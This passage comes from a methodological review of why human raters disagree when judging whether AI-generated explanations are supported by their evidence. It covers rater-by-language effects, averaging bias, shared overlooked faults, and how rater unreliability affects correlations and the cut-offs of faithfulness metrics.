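In both outcomes, the average score falls from 3.5 in English to 2.5 in French, so the language effect is −1. In outcome 1, each rater drops by one point, so subtracting the language effect leaves an interaction of 0. In outcome 2, A drops by two points and B doesn't change, so the interaction is −1 for A and +1 for B. A also goes from being the more generous rater to the harsher one.

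Outcome 1 doesn't show that either rater's standards changed. The translator may have dropped an important qualification, or gaps in the argument may be easier to notice in French. Both raters may also have become stricter, but the scores don't show whether that happened or the texts were worse.

A bad translation can't explain outcome 2 so easily, because both raters read the same French texts. If the translations were worse by one point, A was too harsh on them and B too lenient. If they were as good as the originals, only A became stricter. Either way, at least one rater must have treated the French versions differently than the English ones, so only the interaction is evidence that a rater applies the rubric differently across languages. Researchers who study language exams look for the same pattern, which they call "differential rater functioning", for example when an examiner is harsher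 on one group of candidates than colleagues are.

Agreement figures reported separately for each language would not distinguish the two outcomes. In English and in both French outcomes, the two raters always rank the explanations identically and always differ by one point, so their scores correlate perfectly and quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.50. The figures for each language from Mukherjee and colleagues and from *MEMERAG* therefore can't show whether any rater's standard depends on the language, only how well a group of people agreed on one set of texts.

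A study in only one language has the same problem when it splits up the variance to calculate an ICC, because it can't separate a rater's overall severity from the interaction between rater and language. If severity has a variance of 0.2 and the interaction has a variance of 0.3, the study will find a rater variance of 0.5, with no way to tell that more than half of it is specific to the language.

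Real ratings contain error, so a few explanations aren't enough. Suppose a rater's scores for the same text have a standard deviation of 0.8 points across readings. The two-point gap between A's change and B's change in outcome 2 would then have a margin of error of about 1.6 points with four explanations and 0.5 points with 40.

Two other problems remain even with many explanations. If A is tired and rates all the French texts in one session, the effect of tiredness will look like an interaction. Mixing the languages within each session would help, as would having raters score some of the English versions twice. Translation might also turn a claim that the passage states outright into one that it only implies. A rater who never accepts implied support would then give a lower score while applying the same rule, but a more lenient rater would not lower the score. Someone fluent in both languages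 should therefore check that each claim has the same support in both versions.

None of the studies in this section used this design to test human judgements of evidence support. Shin's study didn't either, because the two sets of explanations that H and L rated did not overlap.

Separating the effect of the rater from that of the subject is harder, because no one can turn an explanation about the King riots into an equivalent one about a clinical trial. Researchers could instead take well-supported explanations on both subjects and add the same kind of fault to each, such as one invented figure. If rater A catches the fault equally often in both subjects but rater B misses it mostly in medicine, that would be good evidence of an interaction between rater and subject. It wouldn't show whether B applied a different standard to the medical texts or just didn't understand them.

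### Raters working in a second language

Many people who rate English texts are not native speakers, so even a study in one language may involve second-language effects. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) collected 2,250 judgements about entailment (whether a statement follows from a text or an image). Most of the 21 annotators were not native speakers of English, and the most common first languages were Italian and German. On average, they had started learning English at about age eight, and they generally rated their own reading and writing highly. They could probably follow the texts, but they might have given different verdicts in their first language.

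None of the students in the TED study was a native speaker of English either. Imamovic and colleagues blame some of the low agreement on weak English, tiredness and lack of interest, but they had no native speakers for comparison. Students with excellent English also disagreed. Two of them, a native speaker of German and a native speaker of Russian, disagreed about whether "And I remember we got really badly lost" was evaluative. Imamovic and colleagues suggest that the words may have different associations for the two students, or that one of them had stopped paying attention, but one sentence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

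Working in a second language could affect ratings in at least two ways. A rater who finds the text difficult may guess more often, which adds error without raising or lowering her average score. Or she may consistently pass fluent explanations because she doesn't notice, for example, that "may reduce" in the passage became "reduces" in the explanation. The second problem would appear as a rater-by-language interaction if her colleagues were reading in their first language. If everyone on the panel had the same difficulty, it would appear as a language effect, and their agreement might even be high.

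A 2023 paper by Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, cited in *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026), had already examined how time and a second language affect one person's consistency in labelling hate speech. Shin's claim to be first could still be correct, since it covers only research on faithful reasoning. Results on hate speech may not apply to judgments of evidence support, because a reader's first language could affect how offensive a phrase feels much more than whether they think a passage supports a claim.

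## Why do careful readers reach different verdicts on the same explanation?

Careful people who rate the King explanation in their first language, with the same passages and rubric, can still make three kinds of error. The first is scatter, which has no steady direction. A rater may give the explanation a 4 on Monday and a 3 on Thursday, or object to a sentence that a colleague accepts, then accept one in the next text that the colleague objects to. The second is a difference in severity, where one rater scores nearly everything lower than another does. The third is shared error, as when every rater remembers the events of 1992 and so accepts the unsupported sentence about the acquittals.

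Agreement statistics can reveal scatter and differences in severity, but not errors that all the raters share. Averaging doesn't remove shared errors either. If one rater's scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points from scatter, averaging ten independent raters reduces it to about 0.25, but if all ten are a point too generous, the average will still be a point too high. To find a shared error, researchers have to check the ratings against something other than each other.

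### Adding up the faults

Two raters can find the same faults and still give different scores because they combine the faults differently. Under a strict rule, one unsupported sentence fails the whole summary. Zhang and colleagues suspected that people who give a summary a single verdict often ignore this rule and pass anything that is mostly supported, a tendency they call averaging bias.

Their test works like this. Take four summaries of three sentences each, with between zero and three supported sentences:

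| Supported sentences | Strict score | Average score | Verdict under the strict rule | Verdict if most sentences are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 1.00 | Pass | Pass |
| 2 of 3 | 0 | 0.67 | Fail | Pass |
| 1 of 3 | 0 | 0.33 | Fail | Fail |
| 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.00 | Fail | Fail |

If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the strict rater's verdicts correlate at 1.00 with the strict scores and 0.77 with the averages. For the lenient rater, the correlations are 0.58 and 0.89. The score that correlates more strongly with a rater's verdicts therefore suggests which rule the rater used.

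Zhang and colleagues had human verdicts on whole summaries but not on sentences, so they had five language models judge each sentence. A model judge's mistakes distort the strict score more than the average. If the judge wrongly flags one sentence of the fully supported three-sentence summary, the strict score falls from 1 to 0, but the average falls only to 0.67. With enough false alarms, even verdicts from perfectly strict raters would fit the averages better than the strict scores. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, this can't happen if the judge's error rate stays below a threshold that depends on the set of summaries.

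The researchers ran the test on four benchmarks, which are standard collections of labelled texts. They also reviewed some "suspicious" summaries, which humans had labelled faithful although all five judges flagged at least one sentence.

| Benchmark | Texts | Sentences per text | Averaging fits better for | Share of passed texts that are suspicious | Flagged sentences that were truly unsupported |
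|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3.3 | 3 of 5 judges | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 2.1 | 5 of 5 judges | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 8.5 | 3 of 5 judges | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 3.6 | 5 of 5 judges | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

The two benchmarks where averaging fits better in every comparison are the weakest evidence about human raters. HaluEval counted the reference summaries of news articles as faithful and had ChatGPT write unfaithful ones, so its verdicts didn't come from raters. Averaging fits better there partly because some of the reference summaries contain unsupported material, such as leftover web links, but no person read those summaries and decided to accept it.

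AggreFact-Other consists largely of short answers and claims, which the software often split badly. When Zhang and colleagues labelled a sample by hand, 54% of the "sentences" were fragments or unclear. If a judge flags a fragment, the strict score is 0 regardless of the rest of the text, while the average still reflects the real sentence beside it. For two of the five judges, the best sentence's score fitted the human verdicts better than the average did, as expected if fragments were the problem. Only 4% of the texts in the hand-labelled sample mixed supported and unsupported sentences, and the strict and averaging rules can give different verdicts only on mixed texts.

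The check on the judges' error rates is also less secure than the paper claims. In the appendix, the confidence intervals cross the threshold for all five judges on AggreFact-CNN and three on AggreFact-Other, although the paper says that all the intervals lie below the thresholds.

DiverSumm is the fairest test because its summaries are long, most of them mix supported and unsupported sentences, and the method works there at any plausible error rate. The result was split, which doesn't rule out that some raters passed summaries that were only partly supported. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the two correlations on DiverSumm showed no gap even when 40% of the verdicts came from a rule that passes any summary with at least half its sentences supported.

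The manual review provides more direct evidence. Reviewers confirmed 61 of the 78 flagged sentences as unsupported, so some summaries rated "faithful" do contain real faults. But the review covered at most 25 summaries per benchmark, and the reviewers were the paper's own authors, who had to label only the flagged sentences and so could tell which ones the judges had flagged. Some of the confirmed faults are also trivial, such as an invitation to click for more Manchester United news and a notice that a government report would be updated. A rater who passed those summaries may have noticed the stray line and sensibly decided that it wasn't a claim.

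Zhang and colleagues then repeated the test inside single sentences. They took about 10,000 summary sentences that people had labelled, had a model split each into about five smaller claims, and had the five judges check every claim. Averaging the claim scores matched the human labels better than the strict score did, for all five judges on both datasets. In one sentence that people had passed, the only error was the number of a council resolution, given as 20-0386 instead of 21-0386. But Zhang and colleagues also reviewed 20 cases where all the judges had flagged a claim in a sentence that people had passed, and confirmed an error in only nine. With that many false alarms from the judges, the strict score would match the human labels badly even if the human raters were strict.

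None of these tests can distinguish a rater who noticed the wrong resolution number and forgave it from one who never noticed it. Both would pass the sentence, but a clearer rule would help only the first. The texts were also summaries, and forgiving an error makes less sense in a chain of reasoning, where one bad step can undermine everything after it. Averaging bias is therefore plausible, and some evidence suggests it occurs, but nobody has yet measured how common it is among people who rate reasoning.

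If some raters average and others are strict, they differ in severity, but only on mixed texts. If all raters average, they share the same error relative to the strict rule. Differences in how raters combine their judgments may also partly explain why the English raters in Shin's study agreed more on the flag than on the scale, since the flag doesn't require combining any.

### Stated or inferred

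H and L, the two raters who judged both sets of explanations in Shin's study, differed widely on the flag itself when they read the same Wikipedia explanations. The rule for adding up faults was fixed, so unless one of them was careless, they must have disagreed about what counts as a fault. They may have drawn the line differently between what a passage states and what a reader can reasonably infer from it.

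Interview research is a useful case because what people mean often goes beyond their literal words. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five language models write one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. A sixth model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored each interpretation for faithfulness, meaning how well it stayed grounded in the context and avoided unsupported information. Four trained people rated 60 of the interpretations for accuracy, nuance and coherence, with three people rating each one.

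The largest gaps between people's ratings and the model judge's often occurred when an interpretation went beyond the speaker's explicit words. In one excerpt a speaker says, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and the interpretation describes the interviewer as astonished. People rated this interpretation 4.89 out of 5 on average, but the judge gave it the equivalent of 2 for adding information "not explicitly stated". In another excerpt a teacher mentions getting "a negative, and then some support", and the interpretation describes frustration with an unreliable system. People rated this one 4.22, and the judge again gave the equivalent of 2.

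Sometimes the judge gave the higher score. A model interpreted "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay" as the speaker describing extensive experience as an educator. The judge gave this interpretation full marks for faithfulness, while people gave it 2.22. Han and colleagues think the judge rewards interpretations that stay close to the surface of the text. That explanation fits the first two cases better than this one, because the quoted words don't mention extensive experience, and a judge that required explicit statements should have marked the interpretation down.

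These cases show how far apart two readings of "supported" can be, but not that people generally read it more loosely than models do. Han and colleagues picked them because the gaps were extreme. The human scores also averaged three qualities, none of them exactly evidence support, and the models had instructions to say what the speaker meant instead of repeating the words. A person might well reward the word "astonished" as an interpretation but flag it in an explanation meant to rest on evidence.

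The human raters also disagreed with each other. The reliability of a single rater's scores was only 0.49 to 0.55, even though this version of the ICC ignores differences in how severely raters score. Some of the disagreement could be about what counts as inference and what counts as invention, but Han and colleagues analysed only the gaps between the averaged human scores and the judge's scores.

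A rater who always insists on explicit statements will be harsher on texts that leave things unsaid than one who accepts inferences. This difference should disappear on texts that spell everything out. A rater with no settled view on inferences will instead judge texts that leave things unsaid inconsistently. The last claim of the King explanation, that the riots took place in the most populous county, is an easy case because the two passages together make it certain. "Astonished" is harder because the support is strong but not complete, and a rubric that only requires a claim to be "supported" doesn't define how much support is enough.

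### What specialists consider relevant

Judging whether evidence supports a conclusion often means deciding which parts of the evidence matter. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023) studied how much two experts in international human rights law agree on which parts matter. The experts read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each article of the human rights convention that a state had allegedly violated, they predicted the outcome and highlighted the passages that led them to it. This gave 76 pairs of a case and an allegedly violated article.

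The experts mostly highlighted different passages. Their average kappa, calculated word by word, was 0.24, with a range of −0.03 to 0.56. On a case of average length, a kappa of 0.24 means they shared only about a third of the longer selection and two fifths of the shorter one. One expert highlighted more than the other, 485 words per pair on average against 373. This apparent difference in severity explains little of the disagreement, since kappa could have reached about 0.85 if the shorter selection had always lain inside the longer one.

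Xu and colleagues sorted the possible reasons for disagreement into six groups, drawing on earlier studies and on discussions with the two experts. The first three groups concern the text and the task, and the other three concern the person judging. For some of the groups, they found a measurable feature of the cases and compared the experts' agreement on cases with and without it.

| Source of disagreement | Form it takes in these cases | Average kappa with and without the feature |
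|---|---|---|
| Genuine ambiguity | Several legal interpretations could justify the outcome | Judges had split over the outcome: 0.34 with, 0.22 without. The Court listed it as a key case: 0.25 with, 0.24 without |
| Flaws in how the text came about | An unclear or repetitive account of the facts | No two groups; kappa fell as the number of paragraphs rose (correlation −0.27) |
| Missing context | The experts didn't know exactly what the applicant had alleged | Allegation absent from the Court's database: 0.09 with, 0.28 without. Article 6, on fair trials: 0.15 with, 0.26 without |
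| Noise | Careless marking or awkward software | Not tested |
| Subjectivity | Personal views, training, knowledge of the case | The experts differed in whether they knew the case: 0.24 and 0.26, no clear difference |
| Change over time | A rater's habits or the case law shift | Not tested |

Agreement fell most on allegations that the Court's database left out. These were usually side issues, and the experts said they needed to know whether an allegation was the main one. Article 6 has many parts, and the task didn't tell them which part the applicant relied on. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from an underspecified task. That seems right, since two experts who filled in the missing details differently would look inconsistent even if they would have agreed once given those details. Side issues may also involve fewer relevant sentences, and kappa tends to fall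 when there is little to mark.

Other results are hard to interpret. The experts agreed more on cases that had divided the judges. Xu and colleagues expected the reverse, and suggest that the law may have settled since. They also report higher agreement when the experts predicted different outcomes, but the coding described in the paper would mean the opposite, so the direction of the effect is unclear. They tested seven features without correcting for the number of tests, and the results for Article 6 and for the number of paragraphs are weak enough that they could be due to chance.

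The study gives good evidence that trained lawyers disagree about relevance, but almost none that they disagree because their background knowledge differs. Its only test of knowledge was whether the experts had come across the particular case before, and this had no effect. Xu and colleagues think experience with similar cases matters more, which is plausible, but they didn't measure it.

Highlighting passages is also more open-ended than checking someone else's explanation. A lawyer who would have highlighted paragraph 12 may still accept an explanation that relies on paragraph 30. Raters would disagree again when they have to decide whether an explanation omits something important, or whether two facts are enough for a conclusion.

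Differences over relevance mostly produce scattered disagreements, with one expert objecting on one case and the other on the next. Each expert may still be entirely consistent, highlighting the same passages again a month later. Xu and colleagues list change over time as a cause of disagreement but didn't ask the experts to repeat any cases.

### Faults that everyone overlooks

High agreement is reassuring only if raters don't all miss the same faults, and stories are a good place to check for this. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) collected short amateur stories and 96 summaries of them written by language models of the time. In one story, the narrator hopes for a valentine, wins a woman's love, and then cuts her heart out of her chest, but the summary describes somebody who dreams of finding love.

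Three paid raters judged the summaries sentence by sentence and found faults in 35 of them. They agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.85, which most researchers would take as proof of good labels, but they missed 25 of the 60 summaries eventually counted as unfaithful, including the one about the valentine. Subbiah and colleagues reached the count of 60 after two more rounds of judging. First, three members of their team judged the same summaries and settled their differences by discussion. Then new raters judged the summaries with the help of possible faults that GPT-4 had suggested, and the team merged the results and threw out bad suggestions.

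The missed faults tended to be small or to depend on a plot twist. In one story a man turns a woman down and his husband insults her, but in the summary one man does both. Such faults are obvious once pointed out, which suggests that the raters were reading for the gist. The authors missed some too. All three agreed on only 46% of the summaries before they discussed their verdicts.

The same study found large differences in strictness between groups of raters. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, passed 97% of the summaries, while freelancers from Upwork passed 64%. The authors passed 45% according to the paper's text but 55% according to its tables, and only 55% fits the number of faults they found. Pass rates alone can't show whether a rater missed faults or forgave them, but this evidence suggests that the leniency came more from missing faults than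 from applying a different standard.

People can also see faults that aren't there when a model suggests them. The raters who read GPT-4's suggestions found 50 of the 60 unfaithful summaries, more than anyone else, but they also rejected about 15 of the 36 sound ones. In one case, GPT-4's output marked it as an error to call a girl named Hope a victim of a curse. The raters agreed because the curse was technically aimed at her father, although she clearly suffers from it too in the story. The suggestions didn't influence all the raters in the same way, though, and agreement among them was low, with a kappa of only 0.23.

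The layout of an explanation can also mislead readers. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people judge model answers in six formats, including a bare answer, plain step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its execution, and a list of smaller problems solved in turn. GPT-5 wrote all the reasoning, on problems it had answered correctly in every format. The researchers then planted a single wrong calculation or false premise in some of the texts. Participants preferred the formats with plans and smaller problems, but they were better at finding the planted errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the formats they preferred, they also saw errors in sound reasoning more often, and showed high trust but little willingness to check.

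The finding is that extra structure makes reasoning look easier to check than it is. This doesn't prove that reasoning text fails to help people evaluate answers, and it doesn't isolate the effect of fluency, because the formats also differed in organisation. None of these studies compared ratings of the same claims written smoothly and clumsily, so the idea that smooth writing hides unsupported claims rests on indirect evidence, such as the missed faults in fluent summaries.

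### Misreading what led to what

Readers of a chain of reasoning also form an impression of which sentences led to which. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether that impression matches the model's behaviour. They took reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had produced for primary-school maths problems, deleted one sentence, and had the model regenerate a later one. If the new sentence differed in meaning, the deleted sentence had influenced the original. Then 80 people with university degrees answered 50 questions, each asking which of four sentences had influenced a marked one.

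Participants were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Background in science or technology, familiarity with reasoning models and time spent on a question made no difference. On half of the questions (25), at least 50% of the participants chose the same answer, and on 15 of those 25 that answer was wrong. Because participants shared these errors, adding more raters would only have made the wrong answers look more secure.

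One question shows why the task is so hard. In the problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the marked sentence gives the length of each sprint. The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though a sensible reader would choose the option that restates all the numbers in the problem. When the remark about going step by step was deleted, the model went on to something else. Deleting the restatement changed nothing, because the model could still get the numbers from the problem.

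A reader who picks the restated numbers correctly identifies what supports the marked sentence and misjudges only what caused it. The result therefore concerns causal faithfulness and doesn't show that people are bad at judging whether evidence supports a claim. It backs up Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that nobody should grade causal faithfulness by reading (Goldberg is an author of both papers).

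Careful readers may disagree because the text doesn't contain the information they need. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step in a model's reasoning changed its chance of reaching its final answer, by having the model continue from that point 50 times. In one geometry problem, the model wrote twice, in very similar words, that it might have made a mistake. The first time, this had no effect on its chance of reaching the final answer, which was correct. The second time, it led the model to find a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. Capable models used as judges identified the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of what was possible. The study didn't test people, but the example suggests that Levy and colleagues' participants would not have succeeded through extra care alone.

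This kind of misreading could still affect ratings of evidence support if a rubric is vague. A rater who believes step 3 produced the answer may check that step closely and skim the others. If all raters make the same mistake, they will skim the same steps and miss the same faults.

### Length, unfamiliar subjects and second languages

Some of these causes probably lead to more disagreement on difficult material, though not all in the same way. Few of the causes listed below have been tested on explanations.

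| Cause | Longer text | Unfamiliar subject | Second language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule or averaging | More disagreement | Little change | Little change, unless raters fall back on a general impression |
| Stated or inferred | More disagreement if more is left unsaid | More disagreement | More disagreement, especially over tone |
| Views of relevance | More disagreement | Unclear | Little change |
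| Overlooked faults | More shared errors | More shared errors | More shared errors |
| Misreading what led to what | Unclear | Little change | Little change |

Strict raters, who require every sentence to be supported, can disagree more often with lenient raters, who require only most sentences to be supported, as explanations get longer. Suppose each sentence has a 5% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. A strict rater will fail 14% of three-sentence explanations and 64% of twenty-sentence ones, while a lenient rater will pass nearly all of both. The two will therefore agree on about 86% of the short explanations but only 36% of the long ones, even though neither rater's standard nor the quality per sentence has changed.

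Raters also have more to overlook in longer texts. Subbiah and colleagues cite earlier work in which judgements varied more on long summaries. In Xu and colleagues' study, the lawyers agreed less on cases with more paragraphs, though this accounted for only about 7% of the variation in kappa.

Readers find it harder to tell a sound inference from an unsupported one when they don't know the subject. A cardiologist who reads "the patient's troponin rose" accepts that the heart muscle may be damaged, but a lay rater has to either flag the step or take it on trust. If some lay raters are more trusting than others, they will disagree more on medicine than on a more familiar subject, such as the Los Angeles riots. If they all trust the explanation, they will make the same errors instead.

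However, readers can make the same errors even when the material is familiar and in their first language. Levy and colleagues' participants were all native speakers of English reading about primary-school arithmetic. Subbiah and colleagues' raters were fluent in English and read stories of about a page. Reading in a second language would probably cause people to overlook more faults, since many of the overlooked faults depended on a pronoun or a double meaning. It should have less effect on whether raters judge strictly or average, because a rater who has found one bad sentence in four faces that choice in any language.

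## What does rater inconsistency do to a metric calibrated on human ratings?

Shin argues that faithfulness metrics tuned only to unstable human ratings "inherit the instability". Psychologists have long been less worried about noisy ratings, which they expect, measure and adjust for. Which view is right depends on whether raters err at random, differ in how severely they rate, or all make the same errors.

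### Scatter weakens correlations

Scatter makes a metric look worse than it is. A correlation is the covariance of two sets of scores (how far they rise and fall together) divided by the product of their standard deviations. If a rater's errors have nothing to do with the metric, they leave the covariance alone but spread the ratings out, so the correlation falls. The attenuation formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904, gives the size of the fall:

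observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Hallmen and André (2026), in *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*, report figures that fit this formula. They used language models to predict how experts would rate 195 simulated counselling conversations. In 85 of these, a student teacher talked to someone playing a parent, and one of four school counselling experts scored the student's overall performance. All four experts also rated 24 of the conversations for helpfulness. The reliability of one expert's helpfulness rating was 0.53, and that of the four-expert average was 0.82. The averages correlated at 0.57 with the original single scores. If the original scores also had a reliability of 0.53, the true correlation is:

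0.57 / √(0.53 × 0.82) = 0.57 / 0.66 = 0.86

Two questions can therefore measure nearly the same thing even when their raw correlation is modest. The 0.86 comes from two sets of human scores, so it isn't evidence about a metric, but the correction works the same way when one of the measures is automatic.

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters from r, the reliability of one:

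reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For the four experts' average rating, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 4 × 0.53 / (1 + 3 × 0.53), or 0.82, which matches the reported value. This doesn't prove that the experts' errors were independent, because both reliabilities are calculated from the same variance estimates and have to agree. The formula is more useful for planning how many ratings to collect. Reaching a reliability of 0.80 takes four ratings per item if the single-rater reliability is 0.53, and 76 if it is 0.05.

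Both formulas assume that errors are independent, and in the counselling study they probably weren't. The expert who gave a conversation its original score was also one of the four whose scores were averaged. If she disliked something that her colleagues didn't mind, she may have marked the conversation down both times, which would raise the observed correlation. If half of each expert's error variance recurred like this, the corrected correlation would be 0.75 instead of 0.86, and if all of it recurred, it would be 0.64. The sample is also only 24 conversations, so the 95% confidence interval for the observed correlation of 0.57 runs from roughly 0.22 to 0.79. After correction, the interval runs from 0.33 to 1.20, although no correlation can exceed 1.

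The attenuation formula also gives a rough limit on how well any metric can match human ratings. A perfect metric would correlate at only √0.53, or 0.73, with one school counselling expert's scores. Hallmen and André's model, trained only on medical conversations, reached 0.60 on the parent-teacher ones, or 0.82 after correcting for the experts' inconsistency. On a set of conversations about vaccination, where the experts' reliability was between 0.77 and 0.85, the model reached 0.52, or 0.56 to 0.59 after correction. The model looks about equally good on both sets when judged by raw correlations, but the corrected ones show that it did better on the parent-teacher conversations.

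The credibility of the corrected values depends on the reliability estimates. Several experts rated six of the vaccination conversations, and Krippendorff's alpha for those ratings was only 0.24. Hallmen and André attribute the low figure to a lack of variation among the six conversations. Using 0.24 in the correction would produce a correlation above 1. The correction therefore needs a reliability estimate from items that vary as much as those in the main study.

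The same arithmetic applies to the test that Shin planned and then dropped, of whether the metric correlated above 0.70 with human ratings. Suppose that one English rater's scores had a reliability of 0.05. The average of three such raters would have a reliability of 0.14, and even a perfect metric would correlate with it at only 0.37. Failing the planned test would therefore not have counted against the metric, and Shin was right not to run it in that form. But Shin could have corrected the estimate for the raters' unreliability. In this example, a metric with a true correlation of 0.70 would show a correlation of about 0.26 over 200 explanations, with a margin of error of 0.13. The corrected range would be about 0.35 to 1, which is very wide but would have made it unlikely that the metric was worthless. If the reliability were really zero, this correction would be impossible.

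Scatter in the ratings does less harm when researchers only want to know which of several metrics is best, because it shrinks every metric's correlation with those ratings by the same factor. If two metrics have true correlations of 0.80 and 0.70, a rating reliability of 0.53 would reduce them to about 0.58 and 0.51, and a reliability of 0.05 would reduce them to about 0.18 and 0.16. The better metric should still come first, but at the lower reliability researchers would need more than ten times as many explanations to be confident that it is better.

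Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, found something similar in simulations of people and model judges rating the same items. Even when the simulated people departed from their considered answer 30% of the time, the effect on which judge evaluators would choose was fairly modest. The effect on individual items was larger. With one rating per item, the decision to allow or suppress an output differed from what the whole population of raters would have decided on 30% of items. The simulation drew the split of opinion on each item at random, which makes contested items common, so the share of differing decisions should be lower where people mostly agree.

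Random rater errors can also distort a metric's cut-off. Suppose 10% of explanations contain an unsupported claim, and a rater gets one verdict in ten wrong at random. She will flag 9% of all explanations correctly and another 9% by mistake. A metric tuned to match her flag rate would reject 18% of explanations, nearly twice as many as it should. Using the majority verdict of three such raters reduces this distortion. If they make their mistakes independently, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of explanations and flags about 12%.

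For scatter, then, the psychologists are mostly right. The ratings remain usable, given enough of them and a decent estimate of their reliability.

### When a metric seems to agree as well as a person

Researchers often judge a metric by comparing its agreement with people to the agreement between people. When raters disagree with each other, this comparison sets too low a standard for the metric. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows the problem on MNLI, a dataset of about 10,000 sentence pairs. Five people labelled each pair by whether one text follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to judging whether evidence supports a claim. The paper compares the majority human label with the majority label from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model, and groups the items by how much the five people agreed.

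| Items | Share of items | Alpha, person with person | Alpha, human majority with model majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of the five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Over all items, the model appears to agree with people slightly more than they agree with each other, but this advantage comes entirely from the contested items. On the items where all five people agreed, which are probably those with the clearest answers, the model gave a different label 11% of the time. Elangovan and colleagues explain why even a random labeller can do well on contested items. When two people disagree, a third answer can't agree with them less than they agree with each other, and on a yes-or-no question it has to match one of them.

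The comparison is also uneven because it measures agreement between individual people but compares the model with the majority vote of five, which is much less noisy than one person's rating. If we treat the alpha of 0.70 as the reliability of a single rater, five raters together have a reliability of 0.92, and a perfect metric should correlate with them at about 0.96. The correlation of 0.72 is well below that limit.

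The gap on the unanimous items needs some caution, though. The human figure is 1.00 because Elangovan and colleagues selected items on which all the raters agreed. A sixth person whose ratings weren't used in the selection would also have fallen short of 1.00, and the fair comparison is between that person and the model.

### A cut-off copies the rater's severity

When researchers use unstable human ratings to choose a metric's cut-off, the cut-off depends on whose ratings they use. In Shin's Korean group, a metric would reject every explanation if set to match H, the harshest rater, but only 5% if set to match L, the most lenient. The metric would rank the explanations in the same order in both cases, so its correlation with any other measure of support would not change.

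Using the same rater for new material wouldn't solve this. If the metric's scores were spread similarly over Shin's Wikipedia and biomedical sets, a cut-off tuned to L's Wikipedia flags would reject about 5% of the biomedical explanations, while L rejected about ten times as many. A team that had only the Wikipedia ratings would have no warning of this, whether L's standard changed or the biomedical texts were worse.

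A high correlation in each language doesn't guard against the problem. Suppose a metric scores six explanations, and a good translation of each into French gets the same score as the original. An English panel and a French panel rate them from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counts as a pass:

| Metric score | English panel's rating | French panel's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
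| 0.6 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The metric correlates perfectly with both panels, but a cut-off of 0.5 reproduces the English verdicts and a cut-off of 0.7 reproduces the French ones. A team that tuned the metric in English and used it in French would pass two explanations that the French panel fails. Since the translations are as well supported as the originals, the French panel is just stricter, and the ratings don't show which panel has the better standard. The metric could also cause a mismatch, for example if the program that checks whether a passage entails a claim gives lower scores in French for the same content.

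Hallmen and André's results are a real case of good ranking with unusable levels, though all their conversations were in German. Their model ranked conversations from a programme it had not trained on at an average correlation of 0.53, better than the 0.42 it reached when trained on that programme's own ratings. But its predictions bunched in the middle of the scale:

| Expert's rating | Model's average prediction |
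|---|---|
| 2 | 3.28 |
| 3 | 3.59 |
| 4 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 3.94 |

If a school failed every student whose predicted score was below 3, the typical student whom the expert rated 2 would pass. Hallmen and André recommend using the model to rank conversations and pick out the weakest, and recalibrating it before reporting its scores as levels. Recalibration needs some ratings from the new programme, so how severely those raters score will still determine the cut-off.

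Severity can affect correlations as well, if different raters judge different items. A mediocre explanation that goes to a lenient rater may then score higher than a good one that goes to a strict rater, and the difference in severity acts like scatter. Changing the scale halfway through can cause the same problem. The teacher programme in the counselling study used a five-point scale for its first 24 conversations and a four-point scale for the other 61, so Hallmen and André had to decide where the four points belonged on the longer scale. They tried several placements with an early version of their model:

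| Where the four-point ratings go on the five-point scale | Correlation with the model |
|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4, 5 (as originally stored) | 0.44 |
| 1, 2.33, 3.67, 5 (evenly spaced) | 0.53 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (shifted down) | 0.58 |

They rejected the placement with the highest correlation. Within each batch taken separately, where the placement makes no difference, the correlation was 0.51. The rejected placement raised it by 0.07 by pushing the later batch down the scale, not by ranking conversations better. They chose even spacing because it gave nearly the same result as the separate batches. A team that picked the placement with the highest correlation would have overstated how well its metric worked.

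On severity, Shin's warning is correct for cut-offs, because a team can't tell from a reliability of 0.53 how strict the raters were. Rankings are safer, as long as the same people rated every item or researchers can adjust for who rated what.

### More raters make shared errors look like the truth

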